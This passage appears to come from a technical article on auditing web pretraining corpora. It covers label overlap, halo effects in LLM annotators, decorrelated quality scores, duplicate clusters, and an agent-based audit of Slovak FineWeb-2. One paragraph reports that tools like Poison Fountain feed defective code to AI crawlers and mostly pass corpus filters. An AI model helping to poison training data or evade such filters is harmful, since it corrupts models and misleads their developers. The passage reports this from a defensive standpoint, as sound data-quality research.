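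Pearson correlation can miss relationships that do not follow a line. Suppose the four pages have reading levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an annotator marks only the middle two as educational. The correlation is 0, although the reading level completely determines the label. Normalised mutual information (NMI) picks up this kind of relationship, and it also works for labels without an order, such as subjects:

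NMI = 2·I(X;Y) / (H(X) + H(Y))

H is entropy, the average number of bits of information in a label, and I is the average number of bits that one label provides about the other. A reading-level label with four equally common values has 2 bits of entropy, and an evenly split yes-or-no label has 1 bit. If the reading level determines the yes-or-no label, I is 1 bit and NMI is (2 × 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.67. NMI ranges from 0 for independent labels to 1 for duplicates.

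### Overlap in Essential-Web

*Essential-Web v1.0* reports the average NMI between its categories for six annotators, on 2,017 random documents and 871 science and technology documents:

| Annotator | Random | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.063 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, which supplied the training labels | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.083 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.092 | 0.103 |
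| Small model that labelled the corpus | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.093 | 0.099 |

The developers call this very weak dependence, but NMI values look smaller than correlations of the same strength. For two yes-or-no labels that each apply to half the documents, an NMI of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33.

The averages leave out one of the two page-type categories and the two broader subject levels, which overlap with other categories by design. The remaining nine categories form 36 pairs, so the average can be low even if one pair is strongly related. If one pair had an NMI of 0.6 and the other 35 averaged 0.064, the overall average would still be the 0.079 in the table.

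NMI can also be close to zero when a relationship matters a lot to an auditor. Suppose 10% of pages are heavily commercial, and 5% of those are educational, compared with 20% of other pages. The other pages are four times as likely to be educational, but the NMI is only about 0.02.

All six annotators labelled the same documents in the same categories, so the differences between them cannot come from the documents. On the random set, DeepSeek-V3's labels overlap about 50% more than GPT-4o's. This could be because DeepSeek-V3 has a stronger halo effect, or because the two models use rare labels at different rates. Distillation raised the average overlap by 16% on the random set and 12% on the other set.

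The low averages are decent evidence that Essential-Web's categories carry different information, but weaker evidence about propella-1's properties. Several of Essential-Web's categories describe a document's subject or type, which a general impression of quality should hardly affect, while many of propella-1's ordered scales rate how good the text is.

### The CuraWeb scores

For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues report Pearson correlations between their scores. These are the values for seven of the nine:

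| | Writing | Coherence | Completeness | Logic | Knowledge | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.69 | | | | | |
| Completeness | 0.57 | 0.56 | | | | |
| Logic | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 | | | |
| Knowledge | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 | | |
| Education | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.25 | |
| Practical helpfulness | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The paper describes the scores as having "high feature independence". That is reasonable for education and practical helpfulness, but not for writing, coherence, completeness and logic, which correlate with one another at 0.56 to 0.69.

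Principal component analysis gives a rough idea of how much separate information a set of scores contains. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible without correlating with the earlier ones. For example, the writing and coherence scores have a correlation of 0.69. When both are rescaled to a variance of 1, the first component is their sum, which captures (1 + 0.69)/2, or about 85%, of the variation, and the second is their difference, which captures the other 15%.

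Applying the same calculation to all seven scores in the table gives a first component that accounts for about 49% of the variation. If the scores were unrelated, each component would account for about 14%. So the scores reflect more than one overall impression, but they clearly amount to fewer than seven separate measurements.

Li and colleagues' scoring method could have raised the correlations. GPT-4o gave all nine scores in one output, after writing its reasons for all of them, and a small model then learned to predict the scores from a single shared representation of the text. Still, the writing and education scores have a correlation of only 0.17, so producing the scores in one output does not make them all agree.

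The rubric may have lowered that figure, because a polished advertisement can get the top score for writing but gets 0 for education. Noise could also account for some of the low values, and Li and colleagues do not report how closely the small model's scores match GPT-4o's.

### Removing the correlations

In *Learning from the Best, Differently*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat correlated scores as a problem in choosing training text. They found that models trained on the highest-scoring documents did worse than models trained on a sample from a wider range of scores. The highest-scoring documents were also more alike, which the researchers attribute to correlated scores.

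In one study, an OpenAI model scored 460,000 documents on 11 dimensions: coherence, conciseness, spelling, knowledge depth, knowledge richness, reasoning, educational value, practical helpfulness, comprehension difficulty, factual accuracy and completeness. Each dimension had its own prompt, so one score could not influence the next within an answer. Nearly all the dimensions still correlated to some degree, although most correlations were below 0.5. Knowledge richness, for example, correlated moderately with both knowledge depth and completeness.

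Using a separate prompt for each property does not remove links between properties that are built into the rubric. The rubric from He and colleagues defines knowledge depth by school grade and comprehension difficulty partly by the education a reader needs, so these two scores should correlate regardless of the annotator. It also lists advertisements as an example of text that scores zero on both practical helpfulness and comprehension difficulty.

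Their method has four steps:

1. Subtract the average from each of the 11 scores and calculate the principal components.
2. Keep the first four components.
3. Train a small model for each component to predict its value from a document's text, and run these models on Nemotron-CC.
4. Select the documents with the highest values on each component, giving each a quarter of the token budget.

The four selections overlapped by less than 2%. He and colleagues then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens chosen in different ways:

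| Selection | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | SciQ | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.0 | 62.7 | 58.3 | 85.5 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| Nemotron-CC high-quality text | 37.3 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 73.6 | 63.4 |
| Best by perplexity | 37.9 | 62.8 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 74.7 | 62.7 |
| Sample from a wider perplexity range | 36.1 | 64.3 | 58.4 | 85.8 | 74.8 | 63.9 |
| Importance sampling | 27.8 | 48.5 | 54.6 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 56.1 |
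| Best by average of four components | 35.3 | 64.8 | 53.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 | 60.0 |
| Sample from a wider range of that average | 39.2 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 80.6 | 75.1 | 62.3 |
| Best on each of four components | 41.6 | 66.9 | 58.4 | 87.2 | 77.4 | 66.3 |

The averages in the table are recalculated from the individual results, because some published averages do not match those results (the paper gives 66.0 for the full method). The paper labels the SciQ column "SIQA", but its appendix lists SciQ, a science test, which fits the scores better.

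He and colleagues also varied the number of components. The average score rose from 57.1 with one component to 61.7 with two, 62.6 with three and 65.6 with four. It stayed at 65.6 with five and reached 66.5 with six. The four-component method scored 66.3 in the main comparison and 65.6 here, so differences of less than a point mean little. Its lead of about three points over random selection is more convincing.

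The results support selecting documents by several different rankings, but they do not show that removing the correlations caused the improvement. To test that, He and colleagues would also have needed to train a model on the best documents from each of several original scores.

A high value on a component does not necessarily mean high quality. With writing and coherence, for example, the second component is the difference between the two scores, so the documents that score highest on it are well written but incoherent. Selecting from later components may help mainly by adding variety.

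The components also depend on the length of the scales. Knowledge depth, reasoning and comprehension difficulty run from 0 to 5, while the others stop at 3 or 4. Subtracting the averages does not correct for this, so the longer scales can have more influence. This may partly explain why the first component mostly reflects knowledge and difficulty.

A more basic problem for an audit is that the method's components are hard to interpret, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody could read a page and check whether it has a high value on the third component. The method also removes correlations regardless of their cause, including those that really exist in the documents.

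### Tests of the halo effect

One way to detect a halo effect is to change a text in a single respect and see which scores move. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with 18 kinds of alteration to 1,000 texts and found that even GPT-4 confused the criteria. For example, putting verbs in the wrong form should lower the scores for grammar and fluency but not for informativeness. If informativeness falls too, the tendency of well-written texts to contain more information can't explain it, because the information hasn't changed.

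In a preliminary test on summaries, GPT-3.5's scores for four criteria mostly correlated with one another much more strongly than human scores did. Its written explanations also used criteria it had not been asked to judge. GPT-3.5 is now old, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 later models on 977 Portuguese student essays, each scored on five skills. Good writers tend to do well on all five, so a plain correlation would exaggerate the halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to adjust for each essay's quality and each judge's strictness, then measured the correlation in the remaining variation in the scores. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

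People did no better than the language models in a comparison on two sets of English essays. On the first set, the median for the models was 0.19, while the two trained human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the median for the models was 0.37, and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for people and models, had suggested that people did better, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

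Sunkavalli also tested asking for one score at a time. With six of the cheaper models, separate requests reduced the median from 0.31 to 0.16, and the value fell for five of the six. This was an exploratory test on essays, and results may differ for web documents.

Both propella-1 and CuraWeb get all their labels for a document from a single output. Neither paper compares this with asking about each property separately, so it is unclear how much of the overlap between properties comes from the format. An auditor could find out by labeling a few thousand documents both ways. If each prompt started with the document, the software would need to process that document only once, limiting the extra compute.

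The halo effect matters most for pages that are good in some respects and bad in another, such as the seller's tutorial on soil acidity. An annotator with a strong halo effect would tend to give such a page labels that agree, so the audit would count too few mixed pages. Random errors can also make pages look mixed when they are not. To check a count of pages with both high educational value and heavy commercial bias, people would have to label the same documents on both properties, because checking each property separately would not show how often the errors occur together.

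## What the audits have found

Idahl and colleagues used the propella-1 labels to compare the quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, four sources of German text, and six languages in FineWeb-2. Other researchers have labelled large corpora by topic, format, and register (the kind of writing, such as news or advertising). They used different annotators and categories, so their results partly check the propella-1 findings.

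### Faults in the top tier of Nemotron-CC

Idahl and colleagues labelled 10,000 documents from each of Nemotron-CC's five quality tiers to check whether high-tier documents are good in every respect. Higher tiers had better content quality and information density on average. But the high tier still contained documents that were heavily commercially biased or pure marketing, had little information, or were missing text.

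Repeating this audit on 50,000 documents would take about half an hour on one H100 GPU, at the speed measured for the largest propella-1 model. The samples are large enough to estimate how often common faults occur. If 5% of a tier's documents have a fault, the sampling error is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Simply pooling the five samples would misrepresent the whole corpus, because the tiers differ in size.

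The audit counts each fault separately and doesn't report how many documents have at least one. If three faults each occur in 5% of a tier's documents, the share with at least one could be from 5% to 15%, depending on how often the faults occur together. A developer who wants pages without any of these faults needs the combined figure, and could calculate it from the published labels for 156 million high-quality Nemotron-CC documents.

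### How a flawed page can score well

Two of the three classifiers behind the tiers were trained on educational scores. The rubric for these scores adds points for useful content but subtracts none for advertising, so a page that sells soil-testing kits can still earn points for its chemistry. The DCLM classifier favors text that resembles instructions and forum answers. A lot of marketing has that form too, since it often addresses the reader, raises a question and offers a product as the answer.

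Thin pages can pass because repetition hardly affects the classifiers' scores. DCLM's fastText model averages over the words and word pairs in a document. A page that prints the same paragraph five times has almost the same average as a page that prints it once, so they score nearly the same. The educational rubric mentions irrelevant material but not repetition.

Incomplete pages can pass because half of a good chapter has the same vocabulary and style as the whole, and a classifier that relies on those features has little evidence that the ending is missing. Hand-written rules might have caught some of the repetitive and broken pages, but Su and colleagues stopped applying such rules to documents that the classifiers rated highly, to keep more text.

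### How firm the tier finding is

The high tier almost certainly contains some flawed pages, but their number is uncertain because some of the labels may be wrong. If none of the 10,000 high-tier documents were heavily commercial but the annotator wrongly flagged 2% of them, the audit would still report 200 heavily commercial documents. A person could check 200 flagged pages in a few days, but Idahl and colleagues do not report doing so.

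The agreement between tiers and labels is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend heavily on language models' judgements. If these models overrate polished text, the tiers and labels will both favour it and will agree for that reason.

Su and colleagues drew the boundaries between tiers according to benchmark results, so their procedure would move advertising out of the high tier only if it lowered the trained model's scores. The audit therefore doesn't show that the tiers fail at their purpose, but it does show that developers shouldn't assume "high quality" text is free of advertising or has been checked for it.

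### What two quality filters let through

Wettig and colleagues provide figures from a different annotator in *Organize the Web*. They used small classifiers, trained on labels from Llama-3.1-405B, to sort their corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. Rules and the removal of duplicates had already cleaned this corpus. They then selected the top 30 billion tokens, or about 15%, by FineWeb-Edu score and separately by DCLM score, and compared the mixtures. These are the shares for some of the formats:

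| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu selection | DCLM selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam or advertising | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Truncated page | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

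Both filters remove most of the openly commercial text. Product pages and spam together fall from 13.7% of the corpus to 4.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 4.2% with DCLM. These figures roughly indicate how much such text could remain in Nemotron-CC's high tier, although that is a different corpus and its high tier keeps a smaller share of each classifier's top-scoring documents.

The filters differ in which faults they catch. Each keeps about 15% of all text, but FineWeb-Edu keeps about 3% of spam and advertising and about 10% of truncated pages, while DCLM keeps almost 10% of the spam and about 4% of the truncated pages. In Nemotron-CC, a page needs a high rank from only one classifier. If its classifiers behave the same way, the DCLM classifier will let in spam that the educational ones would reject, and the educational ones will let in truncated pages that DCLM would reject.

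The selections also differ in topic. Entertainment makes up 8.1% of the corpus, 1.6% of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 8.8% of the DCLM selection. For science and technology, the shares are 4.1%, 15.8% and 8.4%. A developer could not tell from either score that the DCLM selection contains more than five times as much about entertainment as the FineWeb-Edu selection.

Grouping similar documents automatically, as Penedo and colleagues did for FineWeb-Edu, would have missed much of the change in formats. Wettig and colleagues sorted their corpus into 24 such groups, which had a normalised mutual information of 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format. Using 576 groups made little difference. Comparing these groups can show that a filter favours history, but is much less likely to show that it cuts the share of user reviews by nine tenths.

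The format labels match the propella-1 properties only loosely. Each page gets a single format, so a vendor's how-to page could count as a tutorial and be left out of the commercial total. "Product page" includes university course descriptions, and "truncated" includes pages behind a paywall and the text around videos. The small format classifier also makes errors. On pages where Llama was confident, the classifier matched Llama's format 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% in its worst category. A category with less than 1% of the corpus could therefore contain many misplaced pages.

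### Four sources of German text

For their second comparison, Idahl and colleagues kept the language fixed and varied the source. They labelled German documents from two web corpora, FineWeb-2 (496 million documents) and HPLT 3.0 (645 million), and from two smaller collections of 36 million each: FinePDFs, which contains text extracted from PDF files, and German Commons, which contains openly licensed text. The largest differences they report are between FinePDFs and FineWeb-2:

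| | FineWeb-2 | FinePDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Share with excellent content quality | 2.4% | 21.4% |
| Share with high educational value | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Documents with excellent content quality | 11.9 million | 7.7 million |
| Documents with high educational value | 3.0 million | 2.7 million |

The last two rows follow from the shares and the sizes of the collections. FinePDFs also has about twelve times FineWeb-2's share of documents with analytical reasoning, the top label for reasoning. Idahl and colleagues recommend FinePDFs to developers who want text rich in reasoning, and FineWeb-2 to those who need volume. But FineWeb-2 is so much larger that it has more excellent documents in total, and about as many with high educational value. A developer able to filter FineWeb-2 by these labels might want both. Counting tokens instead of documents would favour the PDFs, which tend to be longer.

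Length could also explain part of the difference in reasoning. The propella-1 rubric gives the top label to a document that contains a proof, a derivation or a multi-step argument, and a longer document has more room for one. Suppose every passage of a few hundred words has a 2% chance of containing such an argument, whether it comes from a PDF or a web page. A document of one passage then has a 2% chance of earning the label, and a document of fourteen passages has a chance of

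1 − 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 25%,

which is about twelve times as high. The real difference need not come from length, but length alone could produce one of this size.

Genre matters too, because people tend to use PDFs for reports, theses and manuals, and the rubric's examples of excellent quality include high-quality publications and expert analyses. To separate these influences, an auditor could compare documents of similar length and type, such as legal documents of 3,000 to 5,000 words from each source. The auditor would need word counts from the texts themselves, because the propella-1 label for content length is too coarse. Its top band starts at 2,000 words and puts a long article together with a book.

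This doesn't make FinePDFs less useful to a developer, who gets the arguments either way. But it means the figures don't show that a passage from a German PDF is twelve times as likely to contain analytical reasoning as a passage from a German web page.

Idahl and colleagues say that single-score classifiers would have difficulty capturing these differences. That seems doubtful for FinePDFs, which is ahead of FineWeb-2 on quality, educational value and reasoning, so an educational score alone would probably have ranked the two in the same order. Separate labels are more useful for HPLT 3.0, which the study found to have more fragments and degraded documents than FineWeb-2. A low average score for HPLT 3.0 could have many causes, and these labels identify one.

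Native or fluent speakers have also checked random documents from HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages, 348 per language on average (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025, *HPLT 3.0*). They looked for faults including "artifacts", a category that covers truncated text, leftover navigation and run-together headings. The 95% confidence interval for the share of German documents with artifacts was 0% to 3%, so truncated text is rare in the German part by these readers' standard. If the propella-1 labels put the share of fragments well above 3%, the labels and the readers' checks must use different standards for missing text, and someone would need to compare the two sets of judgements page by page.

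### Six languages in FineWeb-2

Idahl and colleagues then compared the German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish parts of FineWeb-2, all produced by the same processing pipeline. Commercial bias and information density varied most between the languages, while educational value and reasoning were more uniform. They measured variation as the highest share among the six languages minus the lowest.

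A range in percentage points makes rare labels look uniform across languages. Only 0.6% of the German documents have high educational value. If the share in the other languages ran from 0.3% to 1.2%, the range would be only 0.9 points, even though the highest share was four times the lowest. A label whose share ran from 20% to 28% would have a range of 8 points but a ratio of 1.4. Ratios are therefore also needed to judge whether educational text is spread evenly across languages.

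Idahl and colleagues conclude from the differences they found that developers need a separate filtering threshold for each language, because a single one may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. They also think the differences probably reflect what each language's web contains, rather than the pipeline. These two views are hard to reconcile. If "heavy commercial bias" means the same thing in Finnish as in Spanish, a single rule removes the same kind of page from both, and it should remove more from the language with more advertising. Separate thresholds make sense if the label means different things in different languages, but then the measured differences are partly annotator error. Separate thresholds also make sense if a developer has too little text in a smaller language to discard much of it, whatever the source of the differences.

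### Web or pipeline?

A pipeline used for every language can still filter some languages more strictly than others. Suppose 20% of pages are heavily commercial in each of two languages. If the pipeline removes half of these pages in one language, a quarter in the other, and no other pages, the final commercial shares are 11.1% and 15.8%. This could easily happen with rules that count words, punctuation or repeated phrases, because languages differ in all of these. FineWeb-2 adapted its processing to each language for this reason, but adapted settings can also be stricter in one language than in another.

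Differences between two versions of HPLT offer some evidence that processing matters. In version 2.0, the most common specific kinds of text were blogs and encyclopedia articles. In version 3.0, they were news reports and, in the larger European languages, descriptions meant to sell something. Oepen and colleagues think the likely cause is that they began removing copies across all crawls and collections for most languages, rather than only within each one. The same Wikipedia article no longer appeared many times, and the number of languages with at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven. But they also retrained the register classifier and used almost five times as much data from Common Crawl, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from removing copies.

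Besides the web and the pipeline, the annotator could also cause differences between languages. Under the propella-1 rubric, annotators judging quality should adjust their expectations of word count and density for languages like Finnish, which put into one long word what other languages spread over several. This is sensible, but a model could adjust too much or too little, and either error would look like a difference between the Finnish web and the web in other languages.

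Human readers face a similar problem. The HPLT 3.0 results for five of the six languages are given as 95% confidence intervals for the share of documents. "Unnatural" text includes word lists written for search engines, large amounts of boilerplate, and obvious machine translation.

| Language | Artifacts | Unnatural text |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0–3% | 5–13% |
| Italian | 4–11% | 5–14% |
| French | 13–23% | 10–21% |
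| Spanish | 15–23% | 5–10% |
| Finnish | 15–20% | 7–11% |

The languages' confidence intervals mostly overlap for unnatural text, while those for artifacts show large differences. But different people read each language. One of two Czech readers marked 34% of texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%, which Oepen and colleagues attribute to vague definitions and subjective judgement. The confidence interval for Czech was still 24% to 30%, because it accounts only for chance in which documents were sampled. If readers can disagree this much, even the gap between the German and Spanish artifact rates might come from differences between readers.

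### Evidence from register labels

The HPLT register labels come from a classifier trained on human labels, so it should not share the biases of the language models behind propella-1. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes the original version. The classifier's developers fine-tuned a multilingual model on web pages that people had sorted into 25 registers, then extended it from 16 languages to about 100. Oepen and colleagues used an updated version to label text in 104 of the languages in HPLT 3.0.

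The labels support the view that web text differs by language. Narrative text, mostly news, makes up 84% of the Nepali documents and 77% of the Somali and Bengali ones. In seven European languages, the largest register is informational persuasion, which includes descriptions meant to sell and ranges from 31% of documents in German to 37% in Czech. Pipeline settings could account for a few percentage points, but are unlikely to explain a contrast this large.

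Register shares are less informative about the six languages in the FineWeb-2 comparison. Oepen and colleagues report them for two of the six, French and German, where the shares of persuasive text are almost equal at 32% and 31%. A register also describes a text's purpose, not how much selling distorts it, so two languages could have equal shares of persuasive text but different levels of commercial bias.

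HPLT 3.0 also has its own quality score, which combines signals such as length, odd characters and how consistently a document is in one language. A page can score well even if the collection it belongs to is very lopsided. In as many as 25 of the smaller languages, many of them African, more than half the documents come from biblical websites. Careful Bible translations deserve good scores, and thousands of them would have an excellent average, but a model trained on them would see little of how people otherwise write in the language. The score also let through a lot of gambling promotion. The Indonesian phrase for online gambling, "judi online", occurs 24 million times in the corpus.

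### Tests with existing labels

Public labels could resolve some of the uncertainty about FineWeb-2. Idahl and colleagues have released propella-1 labels for German and Finnish documents from both FineWeb-2 and HPLT 3.0. If heavily commercial text is more common in German than in Finnish by about the same margin in both corpora, the choice between these two pipelines has little effect on the gap. If the margin differs a lot between the corpora, the pipelines must account for part of it. A similar margin would be only moderately strong evidence that the German and Finnish webs themselves differ, because both corpora draw on Common Crawl, and their text was extracted with the same software and labeled by the same annotator.

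An auditor could examine the filters directly by labelling the documents that FineWeb-2 discarded. If the languages differ as much before filtering as after, the filters did not create the differences.

An auditor could test propella-1 on pages that exist in several languages, such as a company's product descriptions in German and Finnish. A faithful translation should be as commercial and as repetitive as the original. If propella-1 rates the Finnish versions as less commercial than the German ones on average, the difference comes from the model or the translators, and people who read both languages could check a sample to find out which.

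## What document labels miss

The annotators in these audits read one document at a time and choose labels from a fixed list. Even if every label were right, this method would miss some faults. A page that looks fine can be one of 100,000 near-copies, or have a defect that isn't on the list. It can also contain factual errors that no reader could detect from the page alone.

### Faults that exist only across documents

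Suppose a firm that sells soil-testing kits publishes a page on soil acidity for each of 20,000 towns. The pages differ only in the town's name and one acidity reading. Each is complete, informative and only mildly commercial. Each could also be rated dense, because the propella-1 rubric covers only repetition within a document. An audit would rate all 20,000 pages as decent, although a model trained on one of them would learn very little from the rest.

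Li and colleagues found many clusters like this while building CuraWeb, such as tax and salary calculators with a separate page for every jurisdiction. The largest clusters had hundreds of thousands of pages. These pages had passed the document-score filters and MinHash, the standard method for finding near-copies, which compares short sequences of words. MinHash had already cut the corpus from 23.3 billion to 8.0 billion documents. A second pass compared embeddings instead of words and removed another 19.4%.

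This second pass raised CuraWeb's average value score only from 0.300 to 0.302, so the removed pages must have averaged about 0.29. The scores therefore hardly distinguished redundant pages from the rest. The redundancy mattered, because models trained without the second pass did worse on benchmarks. Comparing embeddings is an imperfect way to find redundant pages, though. GPT-4o judged that 37.5% of the most similar pairs were not duplicates, and Li and colleagues reduced this to 28% by requiring several matches before removing a page.

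Sampling hides copies almost completely. Suppose every document in a corpus of 100 million has exactly one twin, which makes 50 million pairs. A random sample of 10,000 contains any given document with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and both members of a given pair with a probability of about 1 in 100 million. The expected number of complete pairs in the sample is therefore

50,000,000 × (1/10,000)² = 0.5.

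Half the corpus is redundant, and the auditor will probably see no duplicates at all.

Shared ownership is another fact about groups of pages, and it can be missed when each page looks like an ordinary article. In *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) looked for websites whose text comes mostly from language models. They found 18 that used the same advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts between them, on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author. Another 32 sites had the same source code and linked to sites that pay for better search rankings.

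Classifying a site from several pages is also more reliable than classifying it from one. He, Govindan and colleagues missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites in their test when they used a single page per site, and 1.5% when they used 15. They estimate that at least 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 are mostly machine-written. The true share is probably higher, because their detector missed all 67 sites they made with a commercial website builder in September 2026.

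An auditor with a copy of the original corpora could do something similar with document labels, grouping the propella-1 labels by website and looking for sites where thousands of pages have the same unusual combination. Near-identical one-sentence descriptions might also reveal a template. But the share of documents with each label would not show that this further analysis was needed.

### Faults that nobody listed

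A fixed list also limits what an audit can find within a page. *MAMELOSHNLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined the Yiddish part of mC4, about 144,000 pages. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. Another 21.9% were in Hebrew, which uses the same script, and at least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations. Katz and colleagues recognised the translations mainly from web addresses, which showed that a page was one of a site's many automatic language versions.

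None of the 18 propella-1 properties records a document's language or whether a machine translated it. Severe translation errors lower the content quality label, but the rubric defines that property "regardless of authorship origin", so a fluent translation can score well. Propella-1 supports Hebrew, so a well-written Hebrew page in a Yiddish corpus should also get good labels. Idahl and colleagues could add a language property, but they would first have to suspect the problem and then label billions of documents again.

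### Judging truth from the page

Some schemes do try to label correctness:

| Scheme | Closest label to correctness |
|---|---|
| Essential-Web | Technical correctness |
| DataMan | Accuracy |
| propella-1 | None of its own; "questionable information" lowers content quality |
| QuRating | None; "facts and trivia" concerns factual content, not whether it is true |
| CuraWeb | None |

The 11 dimensions that He, Liu and colleagues used to remove correlations also include factual accuracy. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a scheme with a single score for "fact density/accuracy", which makes a page with many doubtful facts hard to score. *Meta-rater* (2025) adds four dimensions: professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness.

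An annotator that sees only the page can check it for contradictions and compare it with what the annotator learned in training. This should work fairly well for school chemistry. It can't catch a page that gives a field's soil pH as 5.2 when the real value was 6.2, because both numbers are plausible. New, local and obscure claims are the hardest to check, and the corpus may contain no second source for them.

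The published tests of these labels don't measure how well annotators catch false claims. *Essential-Web v1.0* measured whether models agreed with one another about technical correctness. Peng and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of five people and found more than 95% agreement, but they used only 20 documents, half of them clearly good and half clearly bad. A better test would take accurate pages, change one fact in each, and count how often the label changes.

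Some evidence suggests that filters for surface quality let through incorrect content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that feed defective text to AI companies' crawlers. Code from one of these tools, Poison Fountain, passed a reproduction of the StarCoder2 code corpus's filters 93.6% of the time, although an audit found defects in about two thirds of the code. The paper recommends checking either the content's correctness or its source.

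Checking a document's source is easier than checking its claims, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) points out that an honest expert can be wrong in a particular case. A list of trusted websites could lower the share of false statements in a corpus without showing which of the remaining pages are false.

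### An audit by an agent

In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to find systematic defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2, which has 26.5 million documents. The model worked as an agent, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. It had no list of properties to check and did not label every document.

The agent had eleven tools and could not change the corpus. It could run unlimited queries on the metadata of all the documents, including their websites, crawl dates, counts of near-copies and profanities, and the results of several language detectors. It could also read text from one document in 13, up to a limit of 300 documents. The prompt did not name any type of defect or mention Czech, which language detectors often confuse with Slovak because the two languages are so similar.

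For each defect, the agent wrote a selector, a database condition that picks out the affected documents. It measured how many documents matched, read some of them, and recorded what the selector caught by mistake. Anyone can then run the selector as a test on a later version of the corpus without using a language model.

Three runs produced seven different selectors. To check them, a native Slovak speaker labelled documents from each selector, mixed with documents from other sources. The labeller did not know where each document came from and could not see its web address. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or was unusable as text.

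| What the selector finds | Share of corpus | Defective, of those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm on free hosting | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, broadest selector | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam with the most profanity | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Translated articles on "slo." sites | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
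| The same, without the content farm | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 2 of 25 |

The labels supported six of the seven findings. These six cover only three separate problems, because the three adult-spam selectors overlap, and so do the two for Czech.

The content farm, which turned up in all three runs, is by far the largest problem. It has 1,408,437 documents on 2,851 hosts, with text assembled from fragments about money, news and other subjects. The pages are long, so they make up 12.3% of all the words in the corpus. The farm hardly existed before 2022, but it supplied 38.7% of the Slovak documents from one crawl in 2023.

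Stricter filtering would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%. Šuppa and colleagues tried higher thresholds for language confidence, the number of near-copies and agreement between language detectors. These thresholds kept 86.6% of the farm's documents and 52.0% of the others.

### Cost and the simpler alternative

Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84, and the finished tests scan all 26.5 million documents in 0.7 seconds. Šuppa and colleagues estimate that classifying every document with the same model would cost about $12,000 to $90,000, depending on how much overhead they include. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since the tests are cheap only because other software had already computed the metadata.

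The comparison also leaves out small annotator models. At the speed Idahl and colleagues measured for their largest propella-1 model, giving each Slovak document 18 labels would take about 270 hours on one H100 GPU. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost around $800, which is still hundreds of times the cost of an agent run but far less than $12,000.

A more serious challenge to the agent comes from a simpler method in the same study. Šuppa and colleagues chose 300 documents by a fixed rule, showed Claude Sonnet 5 the first 400 characters of each, and asked it to propose selectors. They tried four rules:

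| Method | Documents read | Selectors supported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest language confidence | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Random | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Language detectors disagree | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Most near-copies | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| Agent, run 2 | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |

The best fixed rule produced more supported selectors than any agent run, for less than half the cost. Together, the four fixed samples revealed two problems that the agent missed: a smaller adult site network and an advertising widget inserted into unrelated pages. Even the random sample was enough to find the content farm, since at a 5.32% share, about 16 of the 300 sampled documents would come from it.

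The explanation the agent gives with each selector is more distinctive than its measurements. It includes why the pipeline missed the documents and which good documents the selector might catch. The agent also read fewer documents and measured how common each problem was across the corpus. This is useful, but once a selector exists, anyone can count its matches with a query that takes less than a second.

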